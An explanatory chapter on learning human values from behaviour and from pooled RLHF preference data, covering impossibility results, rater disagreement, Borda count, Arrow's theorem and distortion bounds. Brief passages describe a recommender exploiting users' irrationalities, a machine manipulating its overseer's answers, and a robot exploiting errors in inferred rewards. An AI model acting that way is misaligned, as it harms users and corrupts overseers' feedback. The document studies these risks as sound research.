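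Other kinds of ambiguity are harmless, or would largely disappear if the machine observed an optimal person in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that more environments needn't help when the person may err. In Bayesian terms, the machine has to calculate

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

where the sum runs over planners. It can't do this without P(p), a prior over the ways in which people might turn wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about how things are don't imply how they ought to be without a further premise.

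### Why simplicity doesn't help

When too many explanations fit the data, a common remedy is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the simplest planner and reward function that fit the overseer's behaviour take 1,000,000 bits to write as a program. Code that runs this planner on this reward function to produce her policy might add 50 bits. Another 50 might be enough to define a planner that returns that policy whatever the rewards are, and to set every reward to zero. This indifferent explanation then needs at most 1,000,100 bits, hardly more than the simplest explanation. The same argument works for the greedy and anti-greedy explanations.

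A similar trick reverses the overseer's values. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that maps a reward function R to the policy p(−R). Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the original policy, which is how the last row of the table follows from the first. Any sensible account of what she wants therefore has a counterpart in which she wants the opposite, and the two programs differ by little more than a couple of minus signs. Which program is slightly shorter, if either, depends on the programming language.

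These proofs assume a language in which basic operations, such as running a planner or reversing a sign, take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, and say that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, but they can't prove it because "sensible" here means agreeing with human judgements about rationality, which nobody has put into a formula. They base the claim partly on an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation has to include the size of such a mistake in every situation, while the degenerate ones don't.

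Armstrong and Mindermann also note that views about which behaviour is rational differ between cultures, within them, and even within one person over time. These differences suggest that the policy doesn't determine a single sensible explanation, so choosing one takes extra information. They don't show that every sensible explanation is long.

If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate explanations. If it is false, the sensible explanation may also be among the simplest, but the choice between it and its reversed counterpart would still depend on the details of the programming language.

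Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. If the measure includes a program's running time as well as its length, the degenerate explanations still count as simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in the others.

### How bad the worst case is

A machine that doesn't know the reward function might still look for a cautious policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result from research on corrupted reward signals, which limits how cautious it can be. For any policy π that the machine follows, its regret (the reward lost compared with the best policy) satisfies

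max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

So there is always some reward function under which the machine loses at least half of the most that any policy could lose.

The reason is again the sign flip. Take the reward function R with the widest gap G between its best and worst policies. If the machine's policy falls short of the best by x under R, it falls short by G − x under −R, and one of these shortfalls must be at least G/2. Suppose one of the two reports is worth 1 and the other −1, but the machine doesn't know which. If it always writes A, it may lose 2 each time, whereas if it alternates, it loses 1 on average whichever report is better.

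This result holds when any reward function with values between −1 and 1 could be the true one and the machine has no further evidence. It describes the worst case without estimating how likely that case is. A designer who is 99% sure that the overseer prefers A can expect to lose only 0.02 per report by always writing it, but that confidence has to come from something other than the overseer's behaviour.

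### Predicting people better

Christiano argues for a similar view less formally in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" problem, a machine has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano thinks even this problem is far from solved. He expects ordinary progress in AI to make machines good at predicting people, but that would not solve the easy problem, because the table already contains perfect predictions.

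Christiano also doubts that there is a tidy answer, because human decisions come from a mess of interacting processes shaped by evolution. He suggests that if those processes optimise anything, it is probably reproductive success, which isn't the answer a designer wants. Cognitive science might eventually show that the question was badly defined.

He thinks a model of human imperfections would be no easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. He offers little argument for this, and a designer may not need the whole model. For example, a designer who wants to correct for a preference for long reports doesn't have to explain procrastination as well.

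Steinhardt and Evans illustrate the gap between prediction and values with Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a universally effective treatment existed. He may be in denial about the health effects, or believe that he would start again whatever happened. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour across a wide range of imagined situations, but Steinhardt and Evans still expect a good assistant not to offer him cigarettes at random moments. The example is persuasive because most readers already have views about addiction, and they use those views to judge what Bob values, which his behaviour can't settle.

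Such judgements can enter before the machine considers a planner. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a film in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Software that labels the blow as an action treats it as evidence about the pilot's values, so whoever chose the software has taken a position on whether reflexes reveal what people want.

Behaviour can also leave unclear why someone wants something. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having flu. It argues that inverse reinforcement learning recovers only her preferences, so it can record that she values both but not that she values one for the sake of the other. This seems too strong mathematically, since a Markov decision process can reward being free of flu and give vaccination value only as a step towards it. But if Miriam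 always accepts a vaccine that works, her choices fit a reward for vaccination just as well. The difference would matter if a better way to prevent flu became available.

### Adding what observation can't supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions, which are premises about what counts as a value or a mistake, and that nobody can deduce these from observation alone. They are somewhat hopeful because people judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. The impossibility result applies to people too, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity.

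*The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives examples of assumptions that could help separate values from mistakes. One is that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this isn't a good thing. Others might rank moral values above tastes, or remove unconscious prejudices that a person would rather not have. A designer could supply such judgements as labelled examples, but Gorman and Armstrong think a complete list would be too complex to write by hand.

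This approach assumes that shared judgements are the right standard. When people disagree, as they may about a preference for long reports, the designer has to decide whose judgement counts.

The designer could instead define the overseer's values as her answers to certain questions. Armstrong (2016), in *What does an imperfect agent want?*, notes that such answers are at least real data, whereas people don't have access to a "true" reward function. But a machine that maximises her answers has an incentive to manipulate them. Armstrong suggests that the best approach may be an automated way to model human irrationality, though this would still require a definition of what counts as irrational.

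Feedback that the overseer gives under different conditions might also help. Steinhardt and Evans describe the view that people's choices tend to reflect their values better when they spend more resources on them, for example by thinking longer, consulting experts or trying out the options. On this view, the overseer's unhurried choices of A are better evidence of her values than her hurried choices of B, which rules out the greedy explanation. But her behaviour shows only that time pressure changes her choice. The designer assumes that more time improves it, and could be wrong if a confident report is more likely to mislead her when she reads it for longer.

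It is also unclear how much reflection is enough. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) connects methods for removing biases to philosophical theories that appeal to an ideal observer, or to what people would want under ideal conditions. Nobody can reach those conditions, so a machine can't observe what people would choose in them.

A related approach compares what the overseer does with what she approves of in others. This assumes that her values stay the same in both roles while her mistakes differ. If she skips the references both when she writes reports and when she judges them, the comparison won't reveal the mistake.

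A third approach is to restrict the planners that the machine considers. For example, the limited-search model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumes that people plan towards their goals, though imperfectly, which excludes the indifferent and anti-greedy planners.

Steinhardt and Evans show how much the inferred preferences depend on the set of planners a model allows. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last one. After six days, a model that allows only random error assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does it, the model attributes her whole record to a high level of noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring, but only because someone included the right kind of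 error.

Skalse and Abate find that using prior knowledge to restrict the possible reward functions leaves their analysis of ambiguity and wrong models of human behaviour largely unchanged.

The designer could also look for evidence beyond behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Alice has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards can beat. Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls, matching his bet so that both players show their cards. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same action.

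If Alice were a computer program, someone could tell the two apart by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, and the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance. Someone applying the method to a person would have to find the corresponding parts of her brain and know what they represent.

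### An attempt to learn the biases

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference*, tested how much a few assumptions help to separate a person's values from their mistakes. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This isn't enough on its own, because it is also true of someone who consistently minimises the opposite reward function. They therefore also assumed either that the machine knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

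Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and returns a policy. Its structure imitates repeated use of the Bellman equation, but training can adjust the calculation to match how a particular person plans. The network is differentiable, so the machine can calculate how a small change in any reward would change the policy. It can therefore hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards until the network reproduces the observed behaviour.

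When some rewards were known, the machine learned the planner first and then inferred the remaining rewards. When none were known, it trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

The tests used small grids and 12 kinds of simulated people. The first six kinds were optimal, short-sighted, overconfident about their moves, underconfident about them, and two types of hyperbolic discounter. The other six were the same but with random error added. Each method received 8,000 policies, and the first also received the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The score was the true reward earned by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum. The last column shows how often each method predicted an optimal person's moves after the walls had changed.

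| Method | Reward, average of all 12 | Reward, optimal person | Moves predicted, optimal person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assume noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learn planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learn both, starting near optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

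The bottom row illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem in practice. Without assuming that people are close to optimal, the machine predicted moves better than with any other method but learned almost nothing useful about the rewards.

Both successful ways of learning the planner beat the fixed assumptions on average, but they scored only about 7 to 10 points higher than noisy rationality. Shah and colleagues argue that inaccuracies in the neural network outweighed this benefit. When they replaced the network with an exact calculation that assumed near-optimal choice, the score for an optimal person rose to 98.1%.

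Their full results support that conclusion only for the six people without random error, for whom the exact calculation averaged about 96%, against 87% for the planner learned from known rewards. For the six with random error, the exact calculation averaged 48%, against 92% for the learned planner. An exact calculation that allowed for random error might have done much better, but the results don't include one.

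All the people were simulated. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that the assumption that a person has the same biases across many tasks is a strong one, since real people may use different rules of thumb for different kinds of problem.

### Attempts since 2024

*Supervised Reward Inference* removes much of the engineering difficulty. It trains a network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour, rather than learning a planner and running it backwards. For every type of simulated person in the same kind of grid test, this method matched or beat the planner that Shah and colleagues learned from known rewards.

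The method also worked when the demonstrator was not attempting the task. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target position, but the demonstrator only reached towards the target. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal and 0 means getting no closer than at the start, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

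In simpler reaching tasks, the network could learn from demonstrators who consistently reached for the wrong place, as long as the right place could be inferred from the wrong one. The training examples provided the information that Armstrong and Mindermann show is missing from behaviour. The standard experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 situations labelled with their true rewards. When the labels didn't cover every situation the robot might explore, it sometimes found ways to exploit errors in the inferred rewards.

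A simulator can provide such labels because its programmer wrote the reward function. To label the overseer's reports, someone would have to say how much each one is really worth to her, which is what the designer wanted to find out. Labels from simpler tasks would help only if she makes the same kinds of mistakes on them as on the reports.

Language models are another source of assumptions. *PREDICT* (2024) infers a user's preferences from their actions and states them in ordinary language, relying on what it calls language models' "strong priors about human behavior". It reports a 66.2% improvement over copying the user in a task about collecting objects of particular colours and shapes, and a 41.0% improvement over an earlier language-model method in a writing task. But someone who prefers blue squares isn't making a mistake, so success with such preferences is little evidence that the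 method can separate values from errors.

In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates hypotheses about what someone prefers and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. A separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule. The language model therefore provides both the candidate values and the model of the human that links those values to behaviour.

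Using a language model may be a practical way to supply normative assumptions without listing them. Language models learn from text in which people explain one another's behaviour, so they may pick up many of the shared judgements that Armstrong and Mindermann have in mind, along with shared errors. The theorem still applies, because the overseer's behaviour can't show whether the language model's assumptions about her are right.

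### Knowing the mistakes but not the values

Learning how people err also carries a risk, because a machine can exploit mistakes as well as correct them. Gorman and Armstrong illustrate this with a simulated service that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that appeal to a user's preferences, such as its genre, and five that appeal to irrationalities, such as cliff-hangers. The chance that the user watches to the end is

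exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and those the user is most susceptible to. Watching is worth 10 − 100Δ_R² to the user, on a scale where doing something else is worth 0. The tricks therefore make people watch without giving them anything of value.

A system that used people's preferences and irrationalities to get them to watch each video to the end succeeded about 77% of the time, and its users lost about 2.4 points a day on average. A system that always chose the video closest to the user's preferences succeeded only about 46% of the time, but its users gained about 3 points.

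Gorman and Armstrong also tested systems that started with only half of this knowledge and tried to get videos watched. The one that knew users' preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned their irrationalities. The one that knew their irrationalities began by exploiting them as much as it could, then did less harm as it learned what users liked. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for a machine to know people's irrationalities than their values, and that it is better to teach a machine values directly than to have it learn biases and deduce values from behaviour.

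In the simulation, every system that did harm had the goal of getting videos watched, and information about users' preferences only delayed the harm. The system that benefited users had a different goal. Teaching values directly is also difficult, because people can make mistakes when they answer questions about their values.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even a machine with the right reward function for a person can gain by overriding her choices if she isn't fully rational. Their mathematics doesn't yet include a concept of self-determination. If an overseer would rather choose the wrong report herself than have a machine choose the right one, her reward function needs to count who made the choice.

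## Several people treated as one: what pooled feedback teaches

Most of the argument so far has concerned one overseer, who chose report B over report A seven times out of ten. Developers of language models, however, collect comparisons from many raters and usually fit a single reward function to all of them. Feedback is pooled when the designer fits several raters' judgements as if one person had given them.

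The noise model treats any split in pooled answers as random error. If 70% of the answers favour B, the system writes B for everyone. That is right if every rater prefers B but sometimes picks A by mistake. But if 70% of the raters always pick B and 30% always pick A, the system always gives that 30% the answer they don't want.

### Asking the same question twice

A designer can tell noisy raters from firm camps by asking each rater the same question twice. A noisy rater who picks B 70% of the time contradicts herself with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%, while a member of a firm camp never does. Comparing different raters doesn't help, because two raters picked at random disagree 42% of the time whether everyone is noisy in this way or the group is split 70/30 into firm camps.

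*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no analysis of anonymous forced choices can tell these cases apart. It adds the possibility that some raters have no preference but must pick something. The table applies the paper's model to a 70–30 split.

| What lies behind the split | Two raters disagree | One rater contradicts herself |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks B 70% of the time | 42% | 42% |
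| 70% always pick B and 30% always pick A | 42% | 0% |
| 40% always pick B and 60% pick at random | 42% | 30% |

The difference between the two rates measures lasting disagreement. Score a choice of B as +1 and a choice of A as −1, and let m be a rater's average score if she answered the same question many times. Then

(rate at which two raters disagree) − (rate at which one contradicts herself) = ½ × variance of m across raters

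For the firm camps the variance is 0.84, and half of it is the 42 points in the table.

A difference of 12 points, as in the last row, is still ambiguous, because it would also appear if half the raters picked B 94% of the time and the other half picked it 46% of the time. To tell the two cases apart, the designer has to let raters answer that they can't choose.

The designer needs only a few repeated answers to rule out the extremes. If ten noisy raters each answer the same question twice, the chance that none contradicts herself is about 0.4%. Mixtures take more data, and Saravanan and colleagues suggest collecting repeated answers on a small subset of questions.

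The formula assumes that a rater's two answers are independent, given her views. Random error will be counted as conviction if she remembers her first answer and repeats it, and a real change of mind between sessions will be counted as random error. Consistent answers can also come from a bias rather than a value, as when a rater is always swayed by a report's length. Saravanan and colleagues do not claim that all lasting disagreement reflects different values, and they tested their method only on synthetic data.

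### How often real raters agree

*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports how closely raters agreed when comparing chatbot answers in two datasets. Weighted kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

Plain percentages of agreement look better, but they depend on how researchers treat ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which people agreed about 63% of the time when ties counted as answers and 81% when they didn't. In *TaP* (2025), agreement approached 80%, against 60% to 75% in the work it uses for comparison.

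Such figures also depend on which raters developers hire and which answers they show them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, it tended to turn down applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that language models give such similar answers that comparing them in the usual way fails to capture people's differences, even on major divides in values. Raters may therefore agree because they never saw the answers they would have disagreed about.

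According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagree on over 30% of the examples in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and pure annotation error accounts for less than a quarter of those cases. Asking annotators the same question twice would test that estimate, but few researchers do so.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested on a small scale how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better, which fits the assumption that people err more on close calls. Some of the other 24 cases may have been ties the second time, so at most 32% were reversals. This percentage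 cannot be subtracted from a rate of disagreement between raters, because each participant judged answers to her own questions.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistency in existing ratings. In PRISM, a collection of scores for chatbot answers, they found 683 cases where the same rater had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 19.9% of these cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

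The corresponding rate for PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is, was 35.7%. That overstates how inconsistent the raters were, because four of the seven pairs of prompts differed in meaning, and a careful rater should have scored them differently. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes repeat questions as a check on raters' quality. Dropping raters who contradict themselves can change which prompts count as harmful, as well as reduce noise. In PluriHarms, the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards leniency. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, since someone who scores nearly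 everything close to 100 can't be very inconsistent, while random scores average 50, but filtering changes the verdicts either way.

### The voting rule inside the standard fit

If raters hold different views, a single reward function has to combine them into one ranking. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an answer but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity in pooled feedback. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard Bradley-Terry fit ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of the votes in pairwise comparisons with all the options.

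The theorem assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any option any reward, and comparisons that cover every pair equally often. The reason is fairly simple. Leaving aside a small term that keeps the rewards finite, the fit adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted wins match its observed wins:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ (share of raters who prefer a to b)

Both sums run over the options b, and σ is the logistic function. The left side rises with r(a), so an option with more observed wins must have a higher reward.

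Suppose 51 raters rank three reports in the order A, B, C, and 49 rank them B, C, A. Each rater compares every pair once and makes no mistakes.

| Report | Votes against A | Votes against B | Votes against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51 | 51 | 102 |
| B | 49 | – | 100 | 149 |
| C | 49 | 0 | – | 49 |

A wins both its head-to-head votes, but B has the most votes in total and gets the highest reward. With β = 1 and A's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. With these rewards, B should beat A 67% of the time, although only 49% of the raters prefer B. No set of three rewards matches all three results, and B's unanimous win over C raises B's reward.

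Choosing B is arguably a sensible compromise, since everyone ranks B first or second, while 49 people rank A last. Borda count can fail to pick the option that wins every head-to-head vote, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the method's known faults. The paper's broader point is that any method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule. A designer who thinks she is only removing noise has therefore adopted such a rule without considering it.

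The result also depends on which comparisons the designer collects. If she leaves out report C, which nobody ranks first, A beats B by 51 to 49 and gets the higher reward. The same happens if she keeps C but asks about A and B far more often than about the other pairs.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 raters who favour A claim to prefer C to B, the totals become 102 for A, 98 for B and 100 for C, and A wins. These raters need to know roughly how the others will answer, but a coordinated group could find that out.

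Raters can also differ because they had different instructions. In a dataset that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, half the comparisons asked which chatbot answer was more helpful and honest, and half asked which was less harmful. They tested reward models on pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of pairs, and a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons did so in 52.4%. A model trained on both sets did so in 25.1%, which matches neither instruction.

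### When everyone agrees and the fit doesn't

Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if every rater prefers one option to another, the preferred option scores higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the standard fit no longer guarantees this when the reward function has to be a weighted sum of fixed features.

They examine two conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires the fitted ranking to place one option above another whenever every rater prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some permitted reward function agrees with the majority on every pair, the fit returns that function's ranking. Borda count already violates pairwise majority consistency in the example above, where the majority ranking is A, B, C. When reward functions are weighted sums, the standard fit violates both conditions,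 as does a fit with any other penalty from a broad class of convex functions.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the counterexample with six options. This smaller version uses three reports with invented features. A long report scores 2 for length and 1 for accuracy, a medium one scores 1 and 1, and a short one scores 0 and 0. Sixty raters put a weight of 1 on length and 10 on accuracy, so they rank the reports long, medium, short. Forty put a weight of −2 on length and 1 on accuracy, so they rank them short, medium, long.

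The best-fitting weights are 0.27 for length and 0 for accuracy, although all 100 raters value accuracy. The raters prefer the medium report to the short one by 60 to 40, and the long report to the medium one by the same margin. The medium report's reward should therefore lie halfway between the other two, and weighting length alone puts it there.

We now add a copy of each report that is a tiny bit shorter, and we also make the copy of the short report a tiny bit more accurate. Every rater prefers this more accurate copy to the original short report. The fitted reward function still ranks it lower, because it is shorter and the function gives accuracy almost no weight. The unanimous votes for the copy hardly affect the weights, since two nearly identical reports get nearly identical rewards whatever the weights are.

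Ge and colleagues justify the weighted sum by treating all but the last layer of the reward model as fixed. Developers who also train the earlier layers give the model more freedom, so the theorem doesn't establish how often deployed systems override a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a way to fit weighted sums that violates the two conditions less often than the standard method.

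### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to look for a better voting rule, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow from 1951 limits what any such rule can do. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) treats it as the start of modern social choice theory, the study of how groups can decide. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule turns each person's ranking into a ranking for the group. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

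- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- The group ranking is complete and contains no cycles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Borda count violates the condition about pairs, which is why removing report C changed the order of A and B. Pairwise majority votes satisfy it but can produce a cycle, in which the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

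The theorem doesn't imply that all rules are equally bad or that a group can't reach a reasonable compromise. It also applies only to rankings. If the designer knew how much each person liked each option, on a common scale, she could add up the scores and rank the options by their totals. This would respect unanimous preferences, avoid cycles, and compare A with B without considering C.

Under the noisy-rationality model, a rater's answers reveal only β times the strength of their preference, where β is their rationality level. To put raters on a common scale, the designer has to assume something about these levels, for example that they are equal. The designer also needs many answers from each rater, but pooled feedback may contain only one per person.

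### Weak majorities and strong minorities

Suppose the ten choices between reports A and B came from ten people. Seven prefer B by 0.1 each, three prefer A by 1 each, and nobody makes mistakes. B wins seven votes to three, but writing B instead of A gives the seven a total gain of 0.7 and the three a total loss of 3.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Training on pooled feedback would make the chatbot mention the grant less often. This would be slightly more convenient for most users but would seriously harm those who need the money.

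An option's Borda count equals its average percentile across raters, where its percentile for each rater is the share of options that rater places below it, with ties counted as half. A rater can't place an option higher than first, however much she cares about it. This limit isn't always a defect, since a system that gives full weight to the most extreme preferences may also be dangerous.

Borda count does not always pick the option with the highest average value. In the 51–49 example, suppose the 51 raters value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0, and the 49 value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. B then averages 0.95 and A only 0.51, so Borda count is right to pick B. But suppose the 51 value them at 1, 0.1 and 0, and the 49 at 0.8, 1 and 0.9. Now A averages 0.90 and B 0.54, but Borda count still picks B because every rater gives the same answers as before. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method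 based on such comparisons alone can always recover the order of the averages.

Random mistakes help here, because people with weak preferences make more of them. If each person in a large group with the same proportions as the ten readers gives one answer under the noise model, about 45% of the answers favour B at β = 1, so A correctly comes out ahead. At β = 10, 51% favour B, and the share approaches 70% as mistakes disappear.

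### How much average value can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large this loss can be. In their model, each person assigns every option a utility between 0 and 1 and answers comparisons by the noise model, with the same β for everyone. The distortion of a training method is the largest value, over all possible populations, of

(highest average utility that any policy could achieve) / (average utility of the learned policy)

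when the number of comparisons goes to infinity. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get half of what they could have had.

If each person answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

K = (β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

when there are many options. For large β this is close to β/2. For the standard fit, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit of K² and a lower limit that approaches β as β grows.

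| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for the standard fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The bound for all methods comes from an example in which a small minority has strong preferences. At β = 5, suppose about 5% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.02. The minority nearly always votes for the special option, and the majority votes against it only slightly more often than not, so the special option wins half its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other options also split evenly. The answers therefore don't distinguish the special option from the rest, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other. Collecting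 two or more comparisons from each person could reveal the minority, because its members' answers would be correlated, but the standard fit doesn't use this correlation.

The K² limit assumes that training can move the policy anywhere. In practice, developers penalise a language model for moving too far from the original, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their outputs. With such a constraint, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

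Gölz and colleagues construct an example in which most people value option c at 1, option a at 1/β and option b at 0, while a tiny minority values only b. Nearly all the comparisons involving a or b are against c, and the minority is just large enough for b to beat c slightly more often than a does. The fitted reward is therefore higher for b than for a. This would do no harm if the policy could choose c, but the original model almost never produces c, and the constraint prevents the policy from producing it much more often. The policy therefore chooses b over a, although far more people benefit from a.

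If the two options in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion has no upper limit. These examples depend on raters comparing options that the model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the standard method can be when the comparisons follow the original model's distribution of answers. They also prove that the distortion of Nash learning, a game-based alternative, never exceeds K in any of these settings.

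These are all worst cases, and they don't show how much real users lose. The measure also takes average utility as the goal and assumes that a utility of 0.5 means the same for everyone, an assumption that comparisons can't confirm.

### When pooling works

Pooling clearly helps when raters are judging the same thing. Ge and colleagues note that the standard fit suits people who give noisy estimates of a common truth, such as which of two reports contains more factual errors. A majority vote among such raters cancels much of their error, as long as their mistakes are independent and don't come from a shared bias.

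Pooling can also work when tastes differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard fit ranks options by average utility if raters' departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every option, and a mild further condition holds. Ordinary variation in taste may come close to this, but opinions about the Pell Grant don't, because they vary far more than opinions about most advice.

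The other advantage of pooling is that it provides more data. An estimate of one person's log-odds from ten choices is typically off by about 0.7, while a large pool gives the group's average almost exactly. Suppose that raters' true log-odds on a pair vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The group average is then typically off by only 0.3 for any one rater, so it is more accurate for her than an estimate from her own ten choices. If the standard deviation is 2, as it might be on a question that divides people, the estimate from her own choices is much more accurate.

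A designer could therefore pool answers on some questions and keep raters' answers separate on others. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) likewise argues that labelling tasks lie on a spectrum of subjectivity, and that researchers should treat disagreement according to where their task falls on it. To do this, the designer needs to know who gave each answer. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, major public preference datasets have either one rater per example or one label merged from several, and nobody can recover the individual views from a merged label.

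## Modelling the group: subgroups, voting rules and game solutions

A designer who suspects that seven raters like report B and three like report A doesn't have to fit one reward function to all ten. The alternatives differ in whose preferences decide the outcome and in what the designer needs to know about the raters. Some work with anonymous answers, while others require the designer to know which answers came from the same person.

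### A range of rewards for each answer

In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning, which uses anonymous answers but learns a range of rewards for each option instead of one number. In the simpler of their two versions, the reward of option a follows a normal distribution with average μ(a) and spread σ(a). The chance that a rater prefers a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

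where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The other version learns a probability for each of several evenly spaced reward values. In both, training looks for the distributions that make the observed comparisons most likely.

A single pair of reports isn't enough to determine how wide the spread is. If 70% of raters pick B, the gap between the averages must be 0.52 times the combined spread, but the gap and the spread could both be large or both be small. Many pairs together do reveal the spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number to everyone, while those from 0.8 upwards were worth twice their number to half the people and nothing to the other half. These divisive options win half their comparisons against every option below 0.8, whereas an option that everyone valued the same would beat the worse ones and lose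 to the better ones. The method correctly gave the divisive options a wide spread.

To measure disagreement across a whole dataset, they calculate the share of the variation in reward that comes from differences between options:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

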